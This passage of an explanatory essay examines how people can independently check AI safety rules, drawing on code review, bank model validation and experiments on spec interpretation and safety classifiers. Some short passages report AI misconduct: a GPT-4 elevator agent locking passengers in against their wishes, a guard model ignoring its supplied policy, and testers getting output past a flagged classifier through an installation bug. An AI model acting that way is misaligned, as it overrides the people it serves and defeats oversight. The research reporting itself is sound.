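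The study appeared in April 2026 but used older data, and AI models have improved quickly since, so its figures are a poor guide to how well the best current models review code. An AI reviewer that comments on everything would still make it hard for an approver to find the one warning that matters.

### What carries over to safety rules

The findings about attention and understanding probably apply to safety rules, because they concern people more than code. An approver who knows the subject, knows why the author wants the change and has a particular danger to look for should find more problems than one who gets only a draft and a request to sign it. Google's original reason for code review also applies. A colleague who cannot work out what "appears to be under 18" means has found a fault in the dosing rule, even if they know nothing about medicines.

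The biggest difference between reviewing code and reviewing AI safety rules is that code reviewers can often run tests with definite answers. Almost any programmer would agree that a password doesn't belong in an error log, and a test can show whether it ends up there. The pharmacy can replay a thousand old conversations under a new dosing rule and see which answers change, but that won't show whether the new answers are better. If two pharmacists disagree about whether repeating the text on a packet counts as advice, no test can settle it until the policy owner decides what the rule is for.

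Programmers can also predict what a line of code will do more confidently than an approver of a system prompt can predict how a language model will interpret a sentence in future conversations. The detection rates in the Braz experiments may therefore overstate how often approvers would find flaws in safety rules, since those reviewers had a short program to read and an undisputed flaw to find.

Faults in code are also easier to discover after release than faults in safety rules. McIntosh and colleagues could count defects because developers had recorded fixing them. If a chatbot refuses to help a teenager with an inhaler, the teenager may just close the window, and the approver gets no sign that anything went wrong. Without reports of such failures, approvers may not get much better at judging rules, even after years of practice.

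The size of a change is also a less reliable guide to its importance. At Google, the engineers least satisfied with a review included those who had changed one word or two lines, and some said that review had less impact on small configuration changes. Raising the pharmacy's threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 is a small configuration change that takes a few seconds to read, but it could let through many answers that the classifier used to block.

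## What does bank model validation show about independent checking?

Banks use statistical models to decide which loans to make and to estimate how much they could lose on their investments. Before a bank relies on a model, people who did not build it usually examine it, which is called model validation. Unlike the approver of a safety rule, a validator can usually find out later whether the model was right by checking which borrowers repaid their loans.

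US bank supervisors have described good model validation in detail since 2011, but validation in practice has fallen short of that description. For example, JPMorgan Chase's validators approved a model shortly before the bank lost more than $6 billion.

### How validators examine a model

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance, which banks know as SR 11-7, divides validation into three parts. Suppose a bank has a new model that estimates how likely a small business is to default on a loan within a year.

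Validators first assess whether the model is conceptually sound. They read the developers' reasons for choosing the data and the method, compare the method with alternatives, and change the inputs to see how the estimates respond. If the developers used data only from years of economic growth, the validators should ask what the model would predict in a recession. If a tiny change in a firm's revenue doubles the firm's estimated risk, the model may be unstable.

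The second part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the model gives 10,000 borrowers an average default risk of 1.5%, the bank should expect about 150 defaults. If defaults were independent, chance would usually move that number by no more than about 25 either way, so 200 defaults would be strong evidence that the model underestimates the risk. But in a recession many borrowers default together, and validators must work out whether the model was wrong or the year was unusual. Under the guidance, banks should do "back-testing" on a period that the developers did not use to build the model, since almost any model can fit the data it was built on.

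Monitoring continues while the bank uses the model. Staff check that the incoming data are still accurate, that only authorized people can alter the code, and that the estimates stay reasonably close to those of a comparable model. They also study overrides, cases in which a loan officer ignores the model. If overrides consistently lead to better decisions, the model probably needs revision.

Validation can stop a bank from using a model. If it finds significant deficiencies, the guidance tells banks not to use the model, or to use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are fixed.

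### Effective challenge

These steps achieve little if the validators cannot or will not object. The guidance therefore calls for effective challenge, which requires expertise, independence and standing (competence, incentives and influence in the 2011 text).

Expertise includes knowledge of the business as well as statistics. Independence generally means that validators neither build nor use the model and have nothing to gain from approving it. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", and did not treat separate reporting lines as sufficient proof of it. They accepted that developers might be the best people to do some validation work, provided that an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks.

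Validators get their standing from explicit authority, a senior enough boss and support from top management. The guidance suggests looking for a pattern of cases in which validation led a bank to change a model or restrict its use. A company could test its approval process for safety rules the same way, by counting how many drafts changed because an approver objected.

The guidance also explains why a bank can't leave the challenge to the people who use a model. Users tend to question results that hurt their own performance figures and accept results that help them. The pharmacy's chatbot team, which gets a bonus for avoiding referrals, would probably complain about a threshold that sends too many customers to a pharmacist but would have little reason to complain about one that sends too few.

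### What changed in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a much shorter text, SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, reports complaints that supervisors and banks had applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks.

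| Subject | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing |
| Organization of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigor of the review matters more than organizational structure |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general | Complex quantitative methods only, not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
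| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |
| Banks that depart from the guidance | Supervisors expected all banks to conform | No supervisory criticism for departing from it |

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) asks for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and warns about conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models. It also says the quality of validation depends on the review's rigor and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure", which a critic of separation could quote as official support. The 2011 text had already said that independence was not an end in itself, and the new text mainly removes the pressure to adopt a particular organizational structure.

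The agencies attribute the revision to supervisory experience, feedback from industry and advances in modeling. They do not cite a comparison of banks that separated validation with banks that did not, so the change is weak evidence that structure is unimportant. Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management, even though they can't fault a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

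A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. If a bank ran the pharmacy's chatbot, the guidance could apply to the classifier, which turns a message into a numerical estimate, but not to the language model that interprets the system prompt. The bank might then validate the classifier's version of the dosing rule thoroughly and treat the system prompt's version as ordinary text.

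The agencies said they would ask the public for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described this request as planned on July 9, 2026.

Britain has kept stricter rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, makes independent validation one of its five principles, and the regulator expects a named senior manager to take responsibility for managing model risk. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, and it makes no exception for generative AI.

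### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In 2011 and early 2012, its traders in London built up positions in credit derivatives, whose value depends on the risk that companies default. These positions were so large that competitors nicknamed one trader the London Whale. The positions lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

The bank limited the office's risk partly through "value at risk", an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 5%. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own. Management temporarily raised the limit because a new model that would produce a lower estimate was almost ready, according to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012). The bank's Model Review Group approved the new model at the end of the month. The office's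 value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, a US Senate subcommittee later found, although the traders had not halved their risk.

The Model Review Group, which was independent of the traders, noticed that an employee calculated the figures by hand in a series of spreadsheets, a process the group described as "error prone". It approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the investment office would automate the calculation. The office never did, and the group did not follow up.

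The bank's task force, which reported in January 2013, also found that the group had required only limited back-testing and had not questioned the results enough. The model's author worked for the investment office, had never built a value-at-risk model before, and operated this one after it was approved. Staff in the office had pressed for a quick decision. The task force found some evidence that the group hurried its review as a result, and thought the pressure might have made the group more willing to overlook the problems it saw.

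One mistake was found only after the bank had disclosed heavy losses. The spreadsheet measured how far a rate had moved by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates, when it should have divided by their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or about 9.5%. The mistake halved every movement it affected, making the market look calmer than it was. The task force could not determine exactly how much the mistake lowered the value at risk.

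Staff often changed the spreadsheet's formulas, so it is unclear whether the mistake was there when the group approved the model. Even a perfect review in January might have missed it. The safeguard against this is to control later changes, which resembles the separate check at release that NIST proposes for computer systems.

Better back-testing could also have helped. If daily gains and losses followed a normal distribution, losses would exceed a correct estimate at the 5% level on about 12 or 13 of a year's 250 trading days. They would exceed an estimate half as large on about 51. A validator who compared the estimates with actual results could notice a difference that large within a few months, without opening the spreadsheet.

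The investment office's own risk managers were even less able to check the traders. Some did not think they were independent enough to challenge the office's practices. The office's risk committee seldom met, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built the positions.

The board's proposed remedies addressed the standing of risk staff as much as their expertise. The remedies listed in JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) include clearer expectations for the "capabilities, stature, and independence" of risk staff and more systematic reports to directors on model approvals. The board's risk committee would also have to agree before the bank hired or fired its chief risk officer, so an executive could not install a more compliant one without the directors' consent.

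Better validation might not have prevented the loss. The traders chose the positions, and managers disregarded warnings from other measures of risk. JPMorgan Chase also cautioned that regulators might see the facts differently from its own reviewers, and the Senate subcommittee did emphasize the office's interest in a lower figure more than the bank had. On either account, the validators were formally independent but had no full test of the model, and they gave way to people who were in a hurry.

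### When approved models understate risk

Germany offers broader evidence of how often approved models are wrong than a single scandal can, because it let banks calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and a bank may hold less of it against loans that its model rates as safe. Supervisors had to approve the models, but every bank that used one gained from optimistic estimates.

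In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied individual German loans from this period. Banks moved to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the banks' own models with loans still under the older, standardized rules. They could also compare each predicted default rate with the share of borrowers who later defaulted.

In a working-paper version, Behn and colleagues report that the models systematically predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Among 1,000 loans, that is five to ten more defaults than the bank had predicted. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, yet the rules required less capital for them.

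The underestimates could be honest mistakes, since the new system arrived shortly before the 2008 financial crisis and a model built on data from good years will underestimate defaults in a bad one. But this doesn't easily explain why Behn and colleagues found more underreporting at banks that had more to gain from it. The 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* also reports that banks charged higher interest on the loans in question, so lenders seem to have recognized a risk that their official estimates left out.

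These results suggest that an approver may lack the information it needs to check a proposal. A supervisor sees a model's documents and past performance, while the bank knows its borrowers and can choose among many defensible methods. If each choice is slightly optimistic, the supervisor may have no single mistake to object to. A product team that proposes a safety rule has a similar advantage when it selects the examples and tests that the approver sees.

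The European Central Bank's later review of approved internal models found an average of 32 issues per bank in the models for market risk, according to *EU's model study finds problems with bank VAR methods*. An outside inspector with time and access can evidently find problems that earlier checks left in place. However, the average doesn't show how serious the issues were, or how many the banks' own validators had already raised but failed to get fixed.

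### The missing comparison

None of this evidence shows how much separation itself contributes. JPMorgan's validators and the German supervisors were both separate from the authors whose models they checked. Both cases show that a separate checker can approve a bad model, but not whether the authors would have done worse without one. They probably would have, since the JPMorgan model's author ran it for months without noticing the faulty formula, but that is an inference from one case.

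No controlled study appears to have compared validation by separate staff with validation by a model's own developers. Comparing banks that separate these roles with banks that don't would be a poor substitute, because large banks with complicated models tend to have separate validation departments, and the complexity of their models could itself lead to more errors. Banks also rarely publish the models they reject, so outsiders seldom see the faulty models that validation stopped.

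An experiment could separate the effects of independence, information and authority, which are mixed together in real cases. Researchers could plant errors in several lending models, as Braz and colleagues did in computer code, and randomly assign each model to its developer, a colleague from the same team or an independent validator. They could also vary how much data the validator received and whether the validator could block the model.

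### Why safety rules are harder to check against results

Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with actual results, is the best remedy when an approver knows less than the author. A validator can compare a lending model's predicted defaults with the actual number without understanding every assumption in the model. People who approve AI safety rules have far fewer measurable outcomes to check.

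A loan default has a written definition, such as 90 days without payment, and it appears in the bank's records even if nobody looks for it. The pharmacy's chatbot, however, may give a dangerous answer to a customer who never reports it. If the customer becomes ill, the hospital may not know that a chatbot was involved.

It is also hard to know what would have happened if a refused request had been granted. Banks have the same problem with applicants they reject, because they can't see whether those applicants would have repaid. They can at least study similar applicants they accepted, whereas the pharmacy's rule is meant to refuse everyone who appears to be under 18.

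The worst outcomes are also rare. In the earlier example, 10,000 loans were enough to show the error in a model that predicted 150 defaults instead of 200. If the chatbot recommends a lethal dose once in 100,000 conversations, a review of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding no such case. The pharmacy could easily mistake that result for proof that the rule works.

Lending models usually stay in use long enough for a year's results to be informative. A company may replace the language model behind its chatbot several times in that time, and the same sentence in the system prompt may then produce different answers. Old results can still supply test cases, but they no longer reliably show how well the rule works.

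The pharmacy could still adapt the banks' study of overrides. A pharmacist who immediately answers a question that the chatbot refused is acting much like a loan officer who overrides a model, and a high rate of such answers would suggest that the rule blocks too much. The clinical safety lead could read these cases every month without relying on the rule's author to select them. She would still miss customers who gave up before reaching a pharmacist, and she would need other evidence about dangerous questions that the chatbot answered.

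## Can an approver tell from its wording what a rule will do?

The approver of the pharmacy's dosing rule may have little to go on except its wording, "do not give dosing advice to anyone who appears to be under 18". To judge the rule, she has to understand what its author meant and predict what a language model will do with it. She can understand the rule correctly and still mispredict the model. For example, two pharmacists may agree that the rule covers a fifteen-year-old, but the chatbot may still give him dosing advice.

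Experiments suggest that both tasks are harder than they look. These experiments concern rules in ordinary language, like the line in the pharmacy's system prompt. The classifier that does the same job has no wording to read, so approvers need a different way to check it for errors.

### Three customers

The rule looks clear until someone has to apply it to particular people's questions. A reader can follow its words or its purpose, as judges do with laws, and the two approaches can give different results.

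| Customer | Following the words | Following the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A mother asks how much paracetamol to give her six-year-old | Answer, because she is an adult | Answer, because an adult is in charge, or refuse, because a child will take the medicine |
| A 17-year-old who manages her own insulin asks how much to inject after a large meal | Refuse, because she is under 18 | Help her apply the plan from her clinic, because she has to decide tonight, or send her to a pharmacist, because a wrong dose could kill her |
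| Someone who gives no age asks how many sleeping tablets are safe | Answer, because nothing suggests a child | Ask for an age or refuse, because a thirteen-year-old could have typed the same question |

Following the rule's wording gives clearer answers, but not safer ones. An AI that follows it literally leaves the 17-year-old without help and might tell a child how many sleeping tablets to take. Even a strict reader could hesitate over the customer who gives no age, because "appears" is vague.

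Readers who go by the rule's purpose must first decide what that purpose is. If the pharmacist wanted to stop children from dosing themselves, the mother should get an answer, but if he wanted a human to handle every question about a child's dose, she shouldn't. The approver could approve the rule without learning which he meant.

### How often readers disagree

OpenAI's Model Spec is much longer than the pharmacy's sentence and includes examples, but readers disagree about it too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used AI to write requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Five OpenAI models answered such requests. Three judges (Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet,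 OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the whole specification and decided whether each answer complied.

The judges assessed 5,000 answers. Claude and o3 agreed on 68% of them, Claude and Gemini on 72%, and o3 and Gemini on 77%. These figures overstate the judges' consistency, because even judges who guessed would often agree on a question with two possible answers.

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. On average, the three judges found a problem with about 40% of the answers. If they had given verdicts at random at that rate, any two would have agreed 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). Two judges actually agreed 72% of the time on average. That is 20 of the 48 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, so kappa was 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate.

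In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. The judge o3 accepted the answer because the topics it included were sound science. Claude objected that leaving out two well-established theories made the curriculum inaccurate. When another user asked how a bank scores loan applications, o3 objected because the answer lacked a financial disclaimer, while Claude accepted it.

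Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the specification rather than from oversights. They chose requests meant to be difficult, so ordinary conversations would probably cause less disagreement. The judges were AI models, and human approvers who work together might share more assumptions. But easy cases seldom need an approver, and the cases of the three customers at the pharmacy are closer to the difficult ones.

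Readers can also agree that answers comply with a rule but miss important differences between them. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items for self-defense. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others didn't, but the judges passed them all. The dosing rule has the same gap, because a chatbot obeys it whether it sends the 17-year-old to a pharmacist on duty or just ends the conversation.

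Some problems appear only when an approver reads several rules together. Under the Model Spec, models should assume good intentions and also withhold dangerous information, so either answering or refusing a researcher's risky question can violate it. By majority vote of the judges, all five OpenAI models broke the specification on 9.7% of the requests where they differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. An approver who sees only the latest change could easily miss such a conflict.

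### Agreeing on how to read a rule

Vague rules cause disagreement even in ordinary conversations. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from an early version of Claude's constitution. They asked five openly available models whether answers in real chatbot conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

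Unanimity among five judges is a demanding standard, and some of the rules were very hard to apply. One required an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to judge in an answer such as a soup recipe. The judges split on that rule in more than 85% of conversations.

To reduce this disagreement, the researchers turned twelve conventions that courts use for reading statutes into instructions for the models. One instruction was to read a rule narrowly, according to its text, and another was to read it broadly, according to its purpose. On the five rules that had divided the models most, they generally agreed more when they all followed the same instruction than when they had none.

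Many of the methods helped with a rule about making few assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit. So a company can't expect one method to remove the disagreements over all its rules.

Without instructions on how to interpret rules, the models tended to read them broadly, but they read some narrowly. An approver has her own reading habits, which may differ from the model's. If the safety lead takes the dosing rule literally, she will expect the chatbot to answer the mother, but a model that reads it as a rule about protecting children may refuse. Writing the intended method of interpretation into the prompt would at least let her see which reading she is approving.

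### Rewriting the rule

A clearer draft can reduce disagreement much more. He and colleagues had a small model propose new wordings for five other rules and kept the wordings that caused the least disagreement. To measure disagreement, they had one model judge the same conversations twelve times, using a different method of interpretation each time. Their measure, entropy, is 0 when all twelve verdicts match, 0.41 when one differs from the rest, and 1 when they split six to six.

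Across 5,000 conversations that the researchers had not used for the rewriting, average entropy ranged from 0.27 to 0.41 for the five original rules and from 0.02 to 0.10 for the new versions. The worst rule, about minimizing threats to humanity, went from 0.41 to 0.03. That is as if one verdict in twelve had differed from the rest in every conversation before the rewriting, and in only about one conversation in twelve afterwards.

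Some of this improvement may have come from making the rules less demanding. The original privacy rule required an answer to "respect" everyone's privacy, while the new one only forbids it to "infringe upon" anyone's. A soup recipe plainly doesn't infringe on privacy, but judges can disagree about whether it respects privacy. He et al. describe a similar difference between two versions of a rule on torture: one requires the model to oppose torture, and the other only forbids endorsing it. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the versions the researchers selected.

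The pharmacy could get the same kind of improvement by writing "do not state a dose to a customer who has said that they are under 18". Almost all readers would then agree to answer the mother, refuse the 17-year-old and answer the customer who gives no age. But the 17-year-old would still get no help, and a 13-year-old who didn't mention his age could find out how many sleeping tablets to take, which is what the pharmacist wanted to prevent. He et al. acknowledge that their method makes judgments more consistent without guaranteeing that they match what the rule's author intended.

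The pharmacist could instead add exceptions for parents and for people who manage a long-term prescription. That draft would fit his purpose better, but people would disagree about new questions, such as whether the chatbot should believe a thirteen-year-old who claims to be a father. An approver who wanted only agreement would therefore choose the rule without exceptions, even though it is worse.

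### When a model follows the words or the purpose too far

Readers can agree on a rule's purpose and still not foresee what a model will do with it. Researchers had GPT-4, a 2023 model, operate an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or, by doing nothing, let them come to harm. Passengers had told the model that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, the model locked them in the elevator for their own safety. It let them out only after learning that some time had passed.

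The elevator case is a single conversation, but *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 2,360 prompts to test whether models follow published rules. In its main comparison, a model from each company judged the answers of that company's own models. Anthropic's models followed their company's rules 82% of the time and OpenAI's 76%. Google's scored 64%, but they were tested on rules published in 2022 for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot. Some prompts were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't measure how often the models break rules in everyday use.

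A low score also doesn't show whether the model or the rule is at fault. OpenAI's specification required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and admit their lack of training. The judges marked answers that explained how to perform CPR as violations because the instructions were too specific. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording, since CPR would prevent the harm.

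### Predicting a chatbot from its prompt

Two experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how well ordinary people predict a chatbot's behavior from its system prompt. In the first, described in *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote a prompt for an emotional support chatbot and then predicted how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, honesty and formality.

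The researchers compared these predictions with scores from inside the model, the small Llama-3.2-3B. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, under instructions to be empathetic and under instructions to be cold. The difference between the two gave them a direction for empathy, and they scored each prompt by how far it moved the activations in that direction.

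Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyze, and they tended to be too optimistic. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than its scores indicated, and less sycophantic. An author who writes "be honest and supportive" knows what they want, but may not notice that the two instructions can conflict when a user describes a terrible plan.

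For all 15 traits, though, people who predicted more of a trait tended to have written prompts that scored higher on it. An approver with the same skill might be able to tell which of two dosing rules is stricter without knowing how strict either one is. The researchers also had to convert the ratings from a coarse scale, which may have made the predictions look more extreme than people intended.

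Participants in the second experiment were closer to an approver's position, because they read a prompt someone else had written. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 246 people predict six traits of a chatbot, chat with it for ten minutes, and then rate the same traits again. Each person did this with two chatbots, a helpful assistant and one that would play any character the user proposed. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is larger than the one in the earlier experiment but still small.

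In the first session, when nobody could see the scores, the typical error was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-player, on a scale from −1 to 1. Talking to the chatbots didn't help. Afterward, people's ratings were off by 0.64 and 0.69 from the average scores during the chat. Yet participants who never saw the scores felt better able to predict the model at the end of the study than at the start. An approver who tries a chatbot for ten minutes could likewise become more confident without getting better at predicting what it will do.

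In the second session, participants who saw a chart of the trait scores gave modestly more accurate ratings than those who didn't. A chart that changed with each message helped more than one based only on the system prompt. But the people with charts were partly estimating numbers they had already seen. In the 2025 experiment, a similar chart didn't lead people to write different prompts, although those who saw it reported more trust in their chatbot.

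### Whether the scores measure behavior

In both experiments, the internal scores count as the right answers, which is debatable. One participant in the 2026 study asked the role-playing chatbot how to make friends, found it "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. The chatbot's internal empathy score had been negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues count the participant's rating as a large error but acknowledge that the replies read as supportive on the surface.

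For a pharmacy, what the customer reads matters most. If the chatbot's replies are kind and correct, an approver who predicted that was right, whatever the chatbot's activations suggested. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how badly people predict replies. The scores could still be useful if they reveal a tendency that doesn't show up in a short conversation.

The participants were also members of the public recruited online, and they rated broad traits. A clinical safety lead who has read hundreds of the chatbot's conversations should do better, at least on questions about medicines. She would also be predicting something more specific, such as whether the mother gets an answer.

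Neither experiment compared authors' and other readers' predictions about the same prompt. The optimism in the 2025 study is a reason to want a second reader, because someone who didn't write the prompt has less cause to expect it to work. But the errors reported in the 2026 study show only that readers of someone else's prompt were often wrong, not whether its author would have done worse.

### Asking the model to explain itself

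An approver who can't predict the chatbot might ask it to explain its answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer. They then guessed how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question, sometimes using its explanation for the original answer.

The explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and random guessing would have scored about 50%. On altered questions that reversed an assumption in the original, people were right only 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one.

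Hong and Roth are more positive about explanations than one might expect from these numbers. They found that people did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. At other times a plausible detail misled them. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, although the comparison didn't determine how it would answer.

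The study was small and used trivia questions, so it can't show how much explanations would help someone approve a safety rule. It does suggest that an explanation could make an approver feel she understands a rule when she can't predict what it will do. For example, if the chatbot explains that it refused the 17-year-old because "insulin can be dangerous for young people", the safety lead may feel that she now understands the rule, but she still won't know whether the chatbot would refuse an 18-year-old, or a 17-year-old who asks about an inhaler.

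### Same policy, different layout

Even an approver who understood both the rule and the model could be surprised by the effect of a change in punctuation. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini a content policy and asked it to sort requests for music playlists into categories such as hate, self-harm and sexual content. Human moderators had already labeled 2,115 requests. The researchers then rewrote the policy in several styles, keeping its meaning as close to the original as they could.

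The model was most accurate when the policy had sections and bullet points, and least accurate when it was wordy. Putting the same text into different file formats also changed the results. Adding new facts and examples generally improved accuracy, though more for some categories than for others, so length in itself wasn't the problem.

In one comparison, a version with altered punctuation was right 78.9% of the time and a shortened version 79.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet the two versions sorted some of the same requests differently. If two versions of a policy each decide 790 of 1,000 requests correctly, they could make identical decisions or differ on as many as 420. An approver who compares only the averages would call a change from one version to the other harmless, even though some users would get different answers after it.

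An edit to the pharmacy's rules can therefore matter even if no reader would notice a change in meaning. A colleague who turns the dosing rule into a bullet point could change what happens to the 17-year-old without changing the overall number of refusals. Palla and colleagues recommend testing a policy in several plausible formats and recording the reason for each edit. They admit that documenting every small change would be a burden, and they worry that companies will start to prefer rules that models can apply easily, such as "Never discuss doses", over rules that serve people well.

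### How much newer models could help

Most of these experiments used small or outdated models. Current models probably follow instructions more reliably than GPT-4o-mini, and they may be much less sensitive to punctuation and layout. The formatting figures are therefore a poor guide to what an approver would face with today's best models.

Better models won't necessarily remove the disagreements about meaning. The three judges that disagreed over OpenAI's specification were among the leading models of 2025, and they could justify their verdicts. A newer model might treat the mother the same way in all of a thousand conversations. That would make the chatbot easier to test, but the approver still couldn't tell from the sentence in the prompt how it would treat her.

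The model also has instructions besides the pharmacy's sentence. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe a stack of prompts in which the model developer's instructions take priority over those of the company using the model, and the company's over the user's. They argue that writing what looks like a firm rule really adds one more instruction to a stack whose layers may conflict. They want companies to test each prompt in combination with the others, people to be able to contest decisions, and AI to assist human moderators without replacing them.

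Their paper makes an argument about content moderation and reports no new experiments. Still, better models may make this problem worse for an approver, because a model that follows the order of the stack more strictly will override the pharmacy's sentence more reliably. For example, if the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI's August 2026 revision of its principles on teenagers could affect how a later model treats the 17-year-old, even though nobody at the pharmacy changed the rule.

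## Can an approver judge a classifier and its threshold?

The pharmacy's dosing rule also exists as a classifier with a threshold of 0.8. The approver cannot interpret that number until she knows how the engineer trained the classifier and which messages score above the threshold.

She can still choose between two thresholds without technical training if someone translates them into numbers of customers, but she will find it much harder to tell whether those numbers are right.

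### From a written policy to a score

Companies traditionally build a safety classifier by having people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, then training a model on the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from the examples. If the people who labeled the pharmacy's examples treated every inhaler question as a request for dosing advice, the classifier will probably block those questions, even if the policy allows them.

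Anthropic has language models write many of the examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how this works for chemical weapons. The company first lists allowed and forbidden kinds of content in a "constitution", which is separate from the one that describes Claude's character. Allowed content includes lists of common medications, and forbidden content includes instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. An approver with the right expertise can read this constitution and object to it.

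A language model then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords these examples to add variety, and engineers mix in ordinary harmless material before they train the classifiers. An approver could read only a sample of the examples. A finished classifier is a large set of numbers, and reading them would not show her which features of the examples it relies on.

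Finally, engineers choose the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for two classifiers, one for users' messages and one for the model's answers. They kept the combination that caught the most attacks while staying within fixed limits on false alarms. For example, one limit allowed the classifiers to raise the rate of wrongful refusals by at most 0.5 percentage points on the longer conversations in a public collection of real chatbot conversations. An approver could set such a limit before anyone trains a classifier.

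Similar policies can produce very different classifiers. An early classifier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. After engineers expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and improved the training, a version for the same subjects wrongly refused about 1.74%. A version for chemical weapons alone added about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 0.38 percentage points, although the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. By January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had reduced refusals to 0.05% of traffic, measured by running the system in the background before it could block anything (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). An approver who read only the lists of forbidden content could not have predicted these differences.

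*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a similar method that fixes the constitution before generating any examples. The constitution also names legitimate uses to protect, such as journalism and support for victims. This order lets an approver object before the company has paid for training.

Even a good classifier can fail because of the software around it. When testers attacked an early version of Anthropic's classifier, an installation error let them receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Nobody could have found that error by reviewing the constitution, the examples or the threshold.

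### Giving the policy to a model at the moment of use

Instead of training a classifier on examples, a company can give a language model the written policy along with each message to be checked. In October 2025, OpenAI released two models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard, which write out their reasoning and give a verdict. The pharmacist could change the rule by editing a sentence, and the approver could read exactly what the model receives.

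This makes the rule easier to inspect, but its wording can again be ambiguous. OpenAI also warns that the models can be slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still perform better.

A model may also fail to use the policy it is given. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took messages that broke a supplied policy and deleted from the policy only the rules those messages broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply supplied policies, gave that verdict in only 36% of cases. A small general-purpose model did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned at length first. DynaGuard-8B seems to have often applied its own standard of unsafe content instead of the policy. The pharmacy's approver could ask for the same test, because she doesn't need to understand the model to see whether it stops blocking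 messages when someone removes the dosing rule.

The written reasoning is weaker evidence. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that the reasoning should apply the policy correctly and the verdict should follow from that reasoning, but that most evaluations check only whether the verdict is right.

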